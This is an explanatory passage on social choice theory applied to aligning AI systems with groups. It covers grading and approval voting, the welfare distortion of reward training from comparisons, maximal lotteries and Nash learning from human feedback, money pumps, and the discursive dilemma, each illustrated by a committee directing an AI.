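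Grades succeed where rankings fail because two members who both rank release above delay can still grade them differently. But the group's result may then contradict what a majority prefers. Members 1 and 3, a majority, both grade release above delay, yet delay comes first, and it would still come first if release and delay were the only options.

The method also assumes that the members mean the same thing by each grade. Suppose member 1 feels the same as before but grades more harshly and calls the delay "poor". Delay's median falls to "poor", and release wins. The philosopher Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if people may have very different thresholds for awarding grades, the grades contain no more information than rankings, and an impossibility close to Arrow's returns. This is Sen's problem with private thresholds in place of private units. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed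 a more refined version of median grading called majority judgment, insist that voters must share a "common language" of grades but don't define it precisely.

To help its members use grades in the same way, a committee directing an AI could define "acceptable" as "the system may do this without asking me again" and "terrible" as "I would switch the system off to prevent this". Members might still apply the definitions differently, but they could at least discuss particular cases, which is much harder with an unexplained score of 0.8.

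### Majority rule as consent

Approval voting is the simplest grading system, with only two grades. Each voter approves of as many options as they like, and the option with the most approvals wins. Prasad's 2019 talk *Rational group decision-making* defended it as a better interpretation of majority rule. On his view, majority rule means doing what most people consent to rather than what most people prefer.

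His example is three friends ordering a pizza. Two prefer pepperoni to cheese but would accept either, and the third will eat only cheese. Pepperoni wins a majority vote, but cheese is the only pizza all three accept.

Prasad also cites polls of Republican voters taken before the party chose its 2016 presidential candidate. From July 2015 Donald Trump led as the voters' first choice, usually with 20 to 30 per cent. He never led when pollsters asked which candidates people were willing to support. In the last two polls before he won the nomination, he came last on that question, once in a tie. The polls show how much the form of the question can matter, although people may support more candidates in a survey than they would in an election.

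Prasad claims that approval voting satisfies both transitivity and independence, and so overcomes Condorcet's paradox. Its ranking is always transitive because it orders options by their total approvals. But independence holds only if adding or removing an option never changes which of the others a voter approves of, as the committee example shows.

Suppose members approve of every option that they score at 0.5 or more. Member 1 approves of release and delay, member 2 of delay, and member 3 of cancel, so delay wins with two approvals. If cancel then drops out, member 1 has no influence on the result while approving of both remaining options, and may switch to approving of release alone. Member 3 approves of neither but prefers release to delay, and so may approve of release. Release then wins by 2 to 1. When only two options remain and every voter approves of just the one they prefer, approval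 voting is the same as majority voting, so the committee's three two-way votes would form the usual cycle.

Prasad could reply that consent is different from preference. A vegetarian doesn't start to accept pepperoni because the restaurant has run out of cheese. If the committee's members also have fixed standards, delay keeps its lead when cancel drops out. But member 3 then has no say in whether the system releases or delays, despite preferring release. Fixed standards also hide some unanimous preferences. If all three friends were willing to eat either pizza but preferred pepperoni, the vote would be a tie. Approval voting makes most sense where consent means something other than liking an option enough, such as whether a patient will permit an AI to share their records.

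### What comparisons reveal about welfare

Reward models usually learn from comparisons of two outputs, not from utilities or grades that developers could add up. People's choices are somewhat random, and a person with a weak preference is more likely to pick the output they like less. Researchers can try to use this randomness to measure strength of preference, which they couldn't do if everyone always picked the output they preferred.

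Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied how well this can work. They give every person a utility between 0 and 1 for each output, and assume that a person picks x over y with probability

σ(η(u(x) − u(y))),

where σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry assumption and η sets how closely choices follow utilities. Everyone has the same η, so the model simply assumes that utilities are comparable between people. In reality, a careful reader with mild preferences might choose as consistently as a careless one with strong preferences.

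Even with that assumption, comparisons cannot identify the output with the highest average utility. Suppose η is 5. Twenty per cent of people value output A at 1 and output B at 0, and the other 80 per cent value A at 0 and B at 0.1. The first group picks A about 99 per cent of the time, and the second picks B about 62 per cent of the time. A wins almost exactly half of the comparisons, even though its average utility is 0.2 and B's is 0.08.

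If we swap the names of A and B, we get a population in which B is two and a half times as good as A, and the comparisons again split evenly. A developer who sees only the totals cannot tell these populations apart, however many comparisons they collect. This happens because σ flattens at the ends, so the first group's preference is ten times as strong as the second's but moves the result only about four times as far from an even split. Halpern and colleagues note that only a straight-line relation between utility and choice would avoid this.

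### How much reward training can lose

The distortion of a method is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method chooses. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 5 means that people might get only a fifth of the average utility that was possible.

Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes one comparison and there are many possible outputs, no method can guarantee a distortion below

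(η/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵑ)/(1 − e⁻ᵑ),

which is about 2.5 when η is 5 and close to η/2 when η is large. Their proof uses populations like the one above, but with many outputs of which a minority loves only one. Every comparison comes out even, so no method can do better than guess which output that is. A method based on lotteries achieves this limit.

Ordinary reward-model training does worse. If nothing restricts how far training can change the model, training picks the output with the highest Borda score. Its distortion is then at most the square of the expression above, or about 6.4 when η is 5. For large η, its worst case is at least about η, twice the unavoidable loss. The Borda count has infinite distortion when people always pick what they prefer. Randomness in their choices lowers the distortion because it gives some indication of how much they care.

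In practice, developers also penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, and this can make the loss far greater. Suppose η is 5 and there are three outputs:

| Share of people | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

People pick A over B about 71 per cent of the time, and A's average utility is 0.194, compared with 0.03 for B. But if 99 per cent of the sampled outputs are C, almost every comparison that involves A or B is with C. A beats C 3.2 per cent of the time, and B does so slightly more often, 3.6 per cent, because 3 per cent of people love it. The reward model therefore scores C highest and B above A. If the original language model almost never produces C, and the penalty prevents training from changing that, training shifts the model away from A and towards B, which gives people less than a sixth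 of the utility on average.

Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion in cases like this can grow exponentially with η. But the example needs a large mismatch between the outputs that people compare and the outputs that the model tends to produce. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues showed that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. They studied a version of training that limits extreme rewards and found that the distortion grows only in proportion to η, the best possible rate, when the two sets of outputs have the same distribution. They describe the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

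Developers can therefore avoid the worst losses by asking people to compare outputs that the model is likely to produce. This makes ordinary training a tolerable way to pursue total welfare, if that is what the group wants. A smaller loss remains, which no method can avoid when each person makes only one comparison.

### Asking richer questions

Asking the same people more than once can reveal things about strength of preference that asking more people cannot. In the example with two outputs, suppose we ask everyone to choose between A and B twice, and their second answers don't depend on their first. About 62 per cent would repeat their choice, compared with 50 per cent in an indifferent population. This shows that some people care, but not which side cares more, because a population with A and B swapped would repeat its choices equally often. Asking a third time would distinguish the two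 populations, because in the original about 24 per cent of people would pick A every time and only 19 per cent would pick B every time.

Asking about different pairs can be more efficient. Halpern and colleagues describe two studies in which utilities depend on known features of the outputs. In both, one comparison per person was not enough to choose between outputs under a standard that favours equality, but under mild conditions two were enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. A developer could then pursue aims other than the highest total. If one output gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1, the totals are equal, but multiplying utilities instead of adding them favours the first output, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

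Halpern and colleagues also report that asking people to choose the best of three outputs can identify their preferences almost completely, again under suitable assumptions. Other researchers use the time a person takes to answer, since a quick choice may indicate a strong preference. But the person may just read quickly, so anyone using response times must make the same judgement about how to compare people as anyone using scores.

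These methods make it more practical to count strength of preference, but they assume sincere answers. People who know that consistent or quick choices count for more can choose that way even about things that hardly matter to them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) mentions one defence, a training method called the Median-of-MLEs, which uses a median of fitted preference models so that no one person can gain much by manipulating their comparisons. But a median also limits the influence of people who honestly care far more than everyone else, whose strength of preference a ranking also fails to record.

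## The reply that a lottery can settle a cycle

The software committee's rankings form a symmetric cycle. If we replace release with delay, delay with cancel, and cancel with release in every ranking, we get the same three rankings, held by different members. A rule that treats all members alike and all options alike therefore cannot pick any one option. It can give each option a one-in-three chance, and supporters of lotteries think an AI should settle a cycle this way. The draw produces a definite instruction without favouring anyone. It also uses only the members' rankings, so nobody has to compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's.

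### Following a ballot drawn at random

The simplest lottery, which economists call random dictatorship, picks one member at random and adopts that member's first choice. In Condorcet's example with 60 voters, 23 put A first, 19 put B first and 18 put C first, so A has a 38.3 per cent chance of winning, B 31.7 per cent and C 30 per cent.

Members have no reason to lie under this rule. A ballot matters only if the draw picks it, and then its owner does best by having named their real favourite. In 1977 Gibbard worked out which rules that use chance have this property. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, report a corollary that they attribute to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein. With three or more options, random dictatorships are the only rules under which no voter can ever gain by lying and no option has any chance of winning when everyone prefers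 a particular alternative to it. The members may have unequal chances of being picked, but equal chances make the rule fair in a way that an ordinary dictatorship can't be.

Random dictatorship gives voters no reason to be dishonest, but it ignores everything they rank below first place. In the earlier example with nine people, delay beat both alternatives in two-way votes, but it would have only a 22 per cent chance of being chosen by this lottery. If 1,000 members each have a different favourite and all share the same second choice, that second choice is the obvious compromise, but it has no chance of being chosen.

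The rule also gives power to eccentrics. Suppose one member in 1,000 wants an AI agent to delete the group's records, and everyone else ranks that last. One draw carries a 0.1 per cent risk of deletion, but if the agent draws again every day, the chance that it will delete the records within 1,000 days is about 63 per cent.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a language model already resembles a random dictatorship before developers fine-tune it. The model imitates the people who wrote its training data, and those who wrote more have more influence.

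### A game on majority margins

A maximal lottery uses the whole of each ranking. Write M(x, y) for the majority margin of x over y, and p(x) for the probability that a lottery gives to x. The lottery is maximal if, for every option y,

Σₓ p(x) M(x, y) ≥ 0.

If we draw an option from the lottery and put it to a two-way vote against any option y, its expected margin is never negative. We only need to check single options, because the margin against another lottery is an average of the margins against that lottery's options.

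We can also think of this as a game in which two players each secretly name an option. The second player pays the first the majority margin of the first's option over the second's, or collects it if the margin is negative. A player who always names the same option in a cycle will lose to an opponent who names whatever beats it. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some way of randomising at least breaks even, on average, against every opponent, and this is a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and to Peter Fishburn, who developed it in 1984.

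In the 60-voter example, A beats B by a margin of 6, B beats C by 24, and C beats A by 10. Let a, b and c be the three probabilities. All three options must have some chance, because if only two did, the third or one of the two would beat the mixture. The lottery then breaks even against each option:

- against A: 10c − 6b = 0
- against B: 6a − 24c = 0
- against C: 24b − 10a = 0

The solution has a, b and c in the ratio 24 : 10 : 6, which gives A 60 per cent, B 25 per cent and C 15 per cent. Against B, for instance, A's expected contribution is 0.6 × 6, or 3.6 votes, and C's is 0.15 × −24, or −3.6 votes, so these cancel.

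Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A therefore gets the highest probability, although the Borda count elects B. A player who names A loses only if the opponent names C, which the opponent would seldom do because C loses heavily to B. The committee's margins are all equal, so its maximal lottery gives each option a probability of one third.

When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty, so the nine-person group would get delay without a draw. An option that loses to every other option is never chosen, so the member who wants to delete the records poses no risk. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, note that the maximal lottery is unique when the number of voters is odd and nobody's ranking contains ties.

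But voters can manipulate the result. Suppose one of the 17 voters who rank the options B, C, A reports C, B, A instead. The margin of B over C falls from 24 to 22, and the lottery becomes 57.9 per cent A, 26.3 per cent B and 15.8 per cent C. By moving B, their favourite, down the ballot, this voter has made B more likely to win and A, their last choice, less likely. Gibbard's result implies that such a case must exist, because a maximal lottery isn't a random dictatorship.

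One changed vote can also alter the lottery abruptly. In the earlier vote with 1,001 people, majorities preferred release to delay by one vote, delay to cancel by 999, and cancel to release by one. The maximal lottery gives release a 99.8 per cent chance. If one person moves from the group that ranks release first to the group that ranks delay first, delay beats both alternatives, and delay's chance rises from 0.1 per cent to 100 per cent.

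### Merging groups and copying options

The main theoretical argument for maximal lotteries is based on two kinds of consistency. If two separate groups would each choose the same lottery, they should choose it when they vote together. If an option comes in several versions that everyone ranks next to one another, the number of versions shouldn't affect the chances of the other options, and the versions should divide their joint chance as they would if they were the only options.

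Random dictatorship fails the last part. Suppose six people decide whether an assistant should refuse a request or answer it in one of two wordings.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | refuse | wording 1 | wording 2 |
| 1 | wording 1 | wording 2 | refuse |
| 2 | wording 2 | wording 1 | refuse |

Four of the six prefer wording 1 to wording 2. Random dictatorship still gives wording 2 a one-in-three chance and wording 1 only one in six, because it ignores how the people who want to refuse rank the two wordings. A maximal lottery gives wording 2 no chance.

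Brandl and colleagues proved that maximal lotteries are the only rule to meet both requirements, given a few technical conditions, and that no rule without lotteries meets them. The Borda count meets the requirement on merged groups but not the one on copies. Ranked pairs and Split Cycle meet the one on copies but can fail when groups merge. The original proof treated an electorate as a set of proportions, and Brandl and Brandt later extended it to electorates with a definite number of voters. They also found that the theorem needs an unlimited supply of possible options. If the supply is finite, other rules can also meet the requirements, but they return only lotteries that are close to maximal.

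This is a good reason to use maximal lotteries if a group is going to use lotteries. It doesn't show that the group should use lotteries, since someone who dislikes random choice could accept a less consistent rule instead.

### Arrow's conditions for lotteries

In an earlier paper, *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), Brandl and Brandt asked what happens to Arrow's theorem if a group compares lotteries as well as single options. Their group compares lotteries p and q by drawing one option from each and picking a member at random. It prefers p if that member is more likely to prefer the option from p than to prefer the one from q. They proved that only this procedure respects unanimity, treats all members alike, and satisfies a version of independence in which the group's preferences among lotteries over some options depend only on the members' preferences among those lotteries.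 The lotteries it puts first are the maximal lotteries.

The group's preferences are still not transitive, and between single options they match the majority's preferences, including any cycles. But if mixtures are allowed, some mixture is always at least as good, by the group's preferences, as every other option or mixture.

The escape works only if each member prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give the better result, however much better or worse the results are. A member who ranks release, delay, cancel must therefore prefer a two-thirds chance of release and a one-third chance of cancellation to a certain delay. Member 1 of the committee had that ranking but scored delay at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gamble is worth only 0.67 to this member, so they would rather have the delay.

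Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler proved in 1977 that, with four or more options, Arrow's impossibility holds again if members may instead have any preferences based on expected utility. Brandl and Brandt reply that experiments often find people violating expected-utility theory, and that some recent ones support the assumption Brandl and Brandt make. Even so, member 1's attitude is sensible, and Arrow's theorem still applies to a group with members like that, even if it draws lots.

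Two older results are less encouraging about lotteries. In 1978 Salvador Barberà and Sonnenschein studied rules that produce a complete group ranking at random. They required the chance that one option ranks above another to depend only on how the members rank those two. In the committee's cycle, majorities prefer release to delay, delay to cancel, and cancel to release. No ranking can match all three majorities, so the probabilities of matching each one add up to at most 2. If the rule treats all members and options alike, the three probabilities are equal, so each is at most two-thirds. Because the chance depends only on how the members rank the two options, the same limit applies to every two-to-one split, even when there is no cycle. Leaving ties aside, a lone member must therefore prevail over the other two at least a third of the time, as under random dictatorship. For larger groups,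 Barberà and Sonnenschein proved that the chance depends only on who supports the option, and that two sets of members never have more power together than the sum of their separate powers.

Prasanta Pattanaik and Bezalel Peleg reached a similar conclusion in 1986 about rules that draw one option at random from those available. One of their conditions, regularity, requires that adding an option never raise another option's chance of winning. With four or more options, almost the only rules that meet their conditions are random dictatorships, possibly with unequal weights.

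Maximal lotteries avoid the first result because they don't draw whole rankings, so the option a majority prefers can always win when there are only two options. They avoid the second by violating regularity. In the 60-voter example, A is certain to win if the list contains only A and B, but adding C raises B's chance from zero to 25 per cent.

### Training a language model as a player

Developers can train a language model towards a maximal lottery without computing one. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* describes a method named after the Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player in a game can do better by changing strategy alone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with first considering this kind of learning problem. The method works as follows:

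1. People compare pairs of replies, and the developer trains a preference model on their choices. It takes a prompt and two replies, y and y′, and estimates P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a random person prefers y. No reply gets a score of its own, so the model can represent a cycle.
2. Two language models play a game in which each answers the same prompt. The first model's payoff is the estimated probability that a person would prefer its reply.
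3. Training looks for a model π that does as well as possible against its most effective opponent π′, which means solving max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′). The solution wins at least half the time, on average, against any opponent.
4. A penalty discourages each player from moving too far from the original model. With the penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium.

The paper's main algorithm, Nash-MD, never has to find the most effective opponent. In each round the model plays against a blend of its current self and the original model, and the algorithm raises the probability of replies that do well against this blend. If μ is the blend and η is the size of each step, a reply's new probability is proportional to

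μ(y) × exp(η P(y ≻ μ)).

With suitable steps, a standard measure of the gap between the model and the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T rounds, where τ is the strength of the penalty. This guarantee applies when the algorithm can set every reply's probability separately. That isn't possible with a neural network, so the method is only approximate there.

The connection with voting is simple. If n people have strict preferences and always choose what they prefer, then

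P(y ≻ y′) = ½ + M(y, y′)/(2n).

Adding a constant to every payoff and dividing by a positive number doesn't change anyone's best strategy, so this game has the same best strategies as the one on majority margins. For a single prompt, a finite list of replies and no penalty, the trained model is a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that this remains true when some people like two replies equally, provided they choose between them at random.

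A preference model also removes one source of arbitrariness. In the 60-voter example, the reply with the highest reward depended on how often C appeared among the sampled replies. The proportion of people who prefer A to B doesn't depend on how often C appears, so with enough data and an accurate model, the lottery doesn't depend on it either.

Exact copies of a reply are harmless because they divide that reply's chance of being chosen between them. But Halpern and colleagues point out that a near-copy can change the lottery however close it is to the original. Suppose 501 people prefer reply B to reply A and 500 prefer A, so B wins for certain. Then suppose the lottery also includes a reworded version of A that most people like slightly better than A, and that one more person prefers to B. The new version beats both of the others, so B's chance falls from 100 per cent to zero.

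### Experiments on colours and summaries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, by asking it for its favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from imaginary voters, then trained one copy of the model with a reward model and another with a self-play method designed to produce a maximal lottery.

In the first test, two voters ranked red, green, blue and three ranked blue, red, green. The reward-trained model almost always answered red, which has the highest Borda score, while the lottery-trained model almost always answered blue, the majority's favourite. When the researchers removed green, the reward-trained model switched to blue and the lottery-trained model still answered blue. In the third test, the voters' preferences formed a symmetric cycle. The lottery-trained model gave each colour about 33 per cent of the time, while the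 reward-trained model always answered green.

The cycle test is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers rewarded the lottery-trained model for varied answers and made a tenth of each training batch an even mixture of the three colours, to keep the model exploring. Both measures push a model towards equal shares, which was also the correct answer. Condorcet's cycle, with its shares of 60, 25 and 15 per cent, would have been a harder test. The researchers also gave this model the exact vote shares from the data, so the experiment doesn't show how well a learned preference model would work on open-ended text.

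*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* reports a more realistic test, in which models summarised text and PaLM 2 Large, another Google model, judged the summaries. The judge preferred summaries from the best version of Nash-MD to those from ordinary reward training 59.8 per cent of the time. A model trained only against itself won 48.9 per cent of its comparisons with the reward-trained model, and one trained only against the original model won 14.8 per cent. The researchers said they weren't trying to show that either approach was superior, because the two rely on different learned models and they hadn't tuned the settings carefully. The test measured only which summaries an AI judge preferred, not whether the method handled disagreement between people.

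In a cycle, a model trained by self-play to beat its current self may move from release to cancel, then to delay, and back to release, without settling at the equilibrium. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a possible instability in simple self-play, proposes a stabilised version, proves that it converges, and tests it on language models.

### How much welfare a lottery can lose

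A maximal lottery ignores strength of preference, yet it achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion when each person makes one comparison. Gölz and colleagues proved this by bounding people's choices with straight lines. Let η again measure how closely choices follow utilities, and let s be σ(η) − ½. Then

σ(η(u(y) − u(x))) − ½ ≤ (η/4)u(y) − s u(x).

When y is the better output, this holds because the curve is never steeper than η/4. When y is worse, it holds because the curve lies below a line of slope s. If y is drawn from a maximal lottery and x is the best output, the left-hand side is zero or more on average, because the lottery wins against x at least half the time. The average utility of x is therefore at most (η/4)/s times the lottery's. That ratio equals the unavoidable loss given earlier.

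The guarantee still holds when there is a limit on how far training can move the model, if we compare the result with the best one possible within that limit. It also holds whichever outputs people compare. In the earlier example where C made up 99 per cent of the sampled outputs, ordinary reward training moved the model from A towards B, the worse of the two. A method based on lotteries uses the direct comparison between A and B, which A wins about 71 per cent of the time, so it moves the model towards A.

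But asking each person more questions doesn't improve the guarantee, because the lottery uses only the pooled results for each pair. A lottery with the best worst-case guarantee can still give a poor result in a particular case. On the committee's 0-to-1 scores, the lottery gives an expected total of 1.5, whereas delay gives 1.8.

### Harmless prompts and irreversible acts

Nobody is likely to mind if an assistant names a different favourite colour each time. Language models already vary their answers, and when people's tastes differ, variety may serve them better than the same answer for everybody. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider an even spread of answers better aligned with the group than one arbitrary colour when preferences form a symmetric cycle, as in their colour test.

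Releasing a product or deleting records is different, because later draws can't average out a bad one. Brandl and colleagues accept that many people would see a lottery for the American presidency as a failure of democracy. They think random choice suits small decisions that a group makes often, such as where to have lunch. They also point out that ancient Athens chose officials by lot, which many people there considered characteristic of democracy. Their main defence is that a maximal lottery uses chance only when no Condorcet winner exists, and then usually chooses among few options. In simulations with up to 30 options, it chose among fewer than four on average.

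This reduces the number of draws but doesn't make any of them safer. The AI can't tell from the rankings that it can reverse a delay but not a release. A group could require a two-thirds majority for irreversible acts and use lotteries for everything else. That would be prudent, but it would favor the status quo, so the rule would no longer treat all the options alike.

For some decisions, the AI can use the lottery's probabilities as shares instead of drawing a winner. Brandl and Brandt describe 100 delegates whose majority preferences cycle over three budget proposals. A maximal lottery gives the proposals weights of one-sixth, one-sixth and two-thirds, and the delegates can adopt the weighted average as their budget. An AI system could divide computing time between projects in the same way. This works badly if half a project is worthless, and the committee can't release 60 per cent of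 a product.

### One draw or many

If an AI agent holds a new lottery each time a question comes up, its conduct will be erratic. When three options have 60, 25 and 15 per cent shares of the lottery, two separate draws agree only about 45 per cent of the time. An agent that prepares a product's release on Monday may cancel the product on Tuesday, and an assistant may refuse to answer one patient's question after answering the same question from another.

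The obvious remedy is to draw once and keep the result. A model trained on a lottery samples a new reply every time, so the developer would have to record the draw and make the system follow it. Related decisions also need to share a draw. If an assistant draws separately for each medicine, it may warn about a mild one and answer freely about a dangerous one. The members could instead vote on complete policies and draw one of those, but they would have far more options to rank.

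Keeping the result of one draw permanently gives up part of the lottery's appeal. Brandl and colleagues observe that luck evens out over repeated draws, so a cautious member who loses today can expect to win on other days. With a single permanent draw, the losers get no later chance to win. A group can compromise by keeping each result for a fixed period, such as a year, if changing course that often does no serious damage.

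### Fair odds and unwelcome results

Members may agree to a lottery and then reject its result. Suppose the 60 voters agree to the maximal lottery and it selects C, but 42 of them prefer B to C. Those 42 may ask why they should accept C when they are a majority and B is still available because the AI hasn't acted yet.

Defenders can answer that every result would provoke the same complaint. If the group switched to B, 33 voters would want A, and if it then switched to A, 35 would want C. Somebody has to stop the process, and a draw that everyone accepted beforehand is a fairer way to do it than stopping when one side happens to have the votes. Diamond's argument about the indivisible prize supports this view, since people with equal claims can reasonably think that tossing a coin is more respectful to them than simply choosing one of them.

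The answer is convincing when the members want different things for themselves, but less so when they disagree about what is right. A member who believes the release will injure customers doesn't think each side should have an equal chance of getting its way. That member may still accept the lottery to keep the peace with colleagues, but will first want protection against the worst outcomes.

A group that uses a lottery must also decide which one. For the software committee the answer is clear, because every rule that treats all members alike and all options alike must give each option one third. Those odds come from the members' rankings and not from anyone's choice of rule, as the sixth premise of the objection claims. For Condorcet's 60 voters, the odds depend on the rule. Random dictatorship gives A a 38 per cent chance and a maximal lottery gives it 60 per cent. Voters have reason to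 choose random dictatorship if they care most about honest ballots, or a maximal lottery if they care most about majorities.

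## Whether an AI needs a consistent ranking from those it serves

The objection's first premise is that nobody can serve a principal whose preferences are inconsistent. Whether this is true depends on what the service involves. An AI acting for a group may have to carry out a resolution the group has passed, fill a gap in it, or plan a long series of steps with uncertain results.

An AI system doesn't need a consistent ranking from those it serves to follow simple instructions, because carrying out a resolution requires only a decision. If the software committee votes on release against delay and release wins, the system can release the product without knowing how the members feel about cancelling it. Even people who doubt that groups have intentions usually accept that a group can make a decision like this. Doerfler (2017) argues in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?* that the US Congress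 reliably has no collective intentions except the bare intention to enact the text it passes.

### Three approved switches

A series of decisions can do harm even if each one is clear. Suppose the system is preparing the release, any member may propose a switch, and each switch costs one unit of the committee's budget. The last column shows how much the less enthusiastic supporter gains, based on the members' earlier scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

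| Proposed switch | In favour | Against | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| release to cancel | 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| cancel to delay | 1 and 2 | 3 | 0.7 |
| delay to release | 1 and 3 | 2 | 0.2 |

After approving three switches, the committee is back at release with three units less, and every member prefers the starting point. Philosophers call this a money pump because a supplier who charged for each switch could repeat the process until the budget ran out.

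The pump works only while the supporters of each switch think it is worth what they lose by switching. If every member loses the equivalent of 0.25 on their own scale with each switch, member 1 no longer supports moving from delay to release, and the committee stops at delay wherever it started. If the loss is 0.5, member 2 also opposes moving from release to cancel, so a committee that starts at release or delay stays there.

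Lupia and McCubbins's *Lost in Translation* makes a similar point about legislatures. Models in which majorities keep replacing one policy with another assume that holding another vote and changing a policy take no time or effort. In reality, both require people's limited time and attention, and uncertainty about the consequences makes people more reluctant to change. An AI system weakens this protection against endless change because it can draft a proposal, collect the committee's votes and carry out the switch in minutes.

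Foresight also limits the damage. Suppose the members know that the three switches will come up in this order and that refusing one ends the series. They can see that switching to delay will lead back to release, so their second vote is in effect a choice between cancel and release. Members 2 and 3 prefer cancel, so the committee stops there, having paid for one switch instead of three. The system could provide this forecast, though it would need to know which proposals were coming.

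### Limits on changing course

A committee can also adopt a rule against repeated switching, such as one that forbids returning to any option it has abandoned. Under this rule, a committee that starts from release would switch to cancel, then to delay, and stop. It would have spent two units to reach an option that a majority likes less than release. Allowing only one switch would be better, because the committee would stop at cancel, which a majority prefers to release.

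A status quo rule requires more than a simple majority for any change. If it requires more than two-thirds, all three members must agree, and no switch passes. This prevents the loss, but it also favors whichever option came first, perhaps only because the developer made it the default.

With an expiry date, each decision lapses after a fixed period, such as three months. The committee can still cycle through the same options, but it switches at most four times a year, and it can respond when circumstances change.

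The political scientists Shepsle and Weingast, whose work Lupia and McCubbins describe, thought that such rules explain why legislatures are fairly stable. Riker replied that groups choose their rules too, and that the losers will try to change them. If a simple majority can suspend a committee's limit on switching, the limit does little to constrain the committee. The limit is better protected if it is built into the system's settings and only a unanimous vote can remove it, though the committee may regret this if the limit turns out to be a bad one.

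Stopping every cycle would also remove a protection that Buchanan valued, because cycles keep anyone from being permanently in the minority. In each round of the committee's cycle, every member wins two votes and loses one. The 49 per cent in Cederborg's example lack this protection because their opponents agree about everything. Expiry dates preserve more of it than a status quo rule does, because they give each outvoted member another chance.

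### Three judges and one contract

Resolutions also leave things out. Suppose the committee votes for release, and the day before the launch the system discovers a fault that crashes the product for one customer in 500. The resolution doesn't mention faults. To decide whether to go ahead, the system needs some idea of what the members were trying to achieve.

If an AI finds out what a majority of the group it serves thinks about each relevant question and reasons from there, it can run into contradictions even if every member reasons perfectly. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this problem in courts with several judges, and *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) showed how general it is. In the paper's example, the law makes a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

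| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is the discursive dilemma. Under a conclusion-based procedure, the judges vote only on liability, and the defendant wins. Under a premise-based procedure, they vote on whether there was a contract and whether the defendant breached it, the court draws the conclusion from those votes, and the defendant loses.

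Suppose the committee's members agree that the launch should go ahead only if the fault is minor and the date is important. If they split as the judges did, a majority thinks the fault is minor and a majority thinks the date is important, but a majority opposes the launch.

A premise-based procedure can even reach a conclusion that every member of the group rejects. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers would give up a pay rise to buy a safety device only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different claim, so two of the three accept each one, and the procedure approves the purchase even though all three workers oppose it.

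List and Pettit proved that no procedure like majority voting avoids the problem. Take a group of at least two people who judge two claims, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its negation. The procedure should meet three conditions:

- Universal domain: it accepts every combination of individual judgments in which each person is complete, consistent and logical.
- Anonymity: it treats all members alike.
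- Systematicity: it treats all claims alike, so the group's answer on each claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

No such procedure always gives group judgments that are complete, consistent and closed under logic, meaning that the group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts.

The proof for three people uses the judges' pattern of answers. Anonymity and systematicity imply that the group's answer depends only on how many people accept a claim. Two people accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both P and Q", so the group must accept all three claims or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "both P and Q", which implies P, a claim it has rejected. A larger odd group fails in the same way if the extra members come in pairs who disagree about everything. In an even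 group, "both P and Q" and "not both P and Q" can have equal support, and the group must then accept both of these claims or neither.

Every way to avoid contradictions therefore has a drawback. The group can give one person authority to settle them. It can act only on claims supported by a majority of more than (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of claims. This rules out contradictions but leaves many questions open. The three judges would have to be unanimous, and they aren't on any claim. The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, because the group votes on some claims and deduces the others. List and Pettit point out that people may disagree about which claims to treat as premises.

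With the premise-based procedure, an AI can apply the group's reasons to cases nobody foresaw. The conclusion-based procedure requires a new vote for each case, but it never overrules a majority on what the system does. A sensible compromise is to let the system reason from agreed premises in routine cases and ask for a vote on the conclusion before it does anything serious.

The problem can also build up over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending. If the party refuses to borrow, its first two decisions require those cuts, but a majority may oppose them. An AI that has to follow several months of resolutions could easily face the same conflict.

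### Whether a legislature can intend anything

Judges were filling gaps in the decisions of groups long before AI systems were. When a statute doesn't clearly cover a case, they often ask what the legislature intended. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992) that this question makes no sense, because legislative intent is "an internally inconsistent, self-contradictory expression". Since majorities can cycle, a law may have passed because of the order of the votes. Legislators may also vote for the same bill with different intentions.

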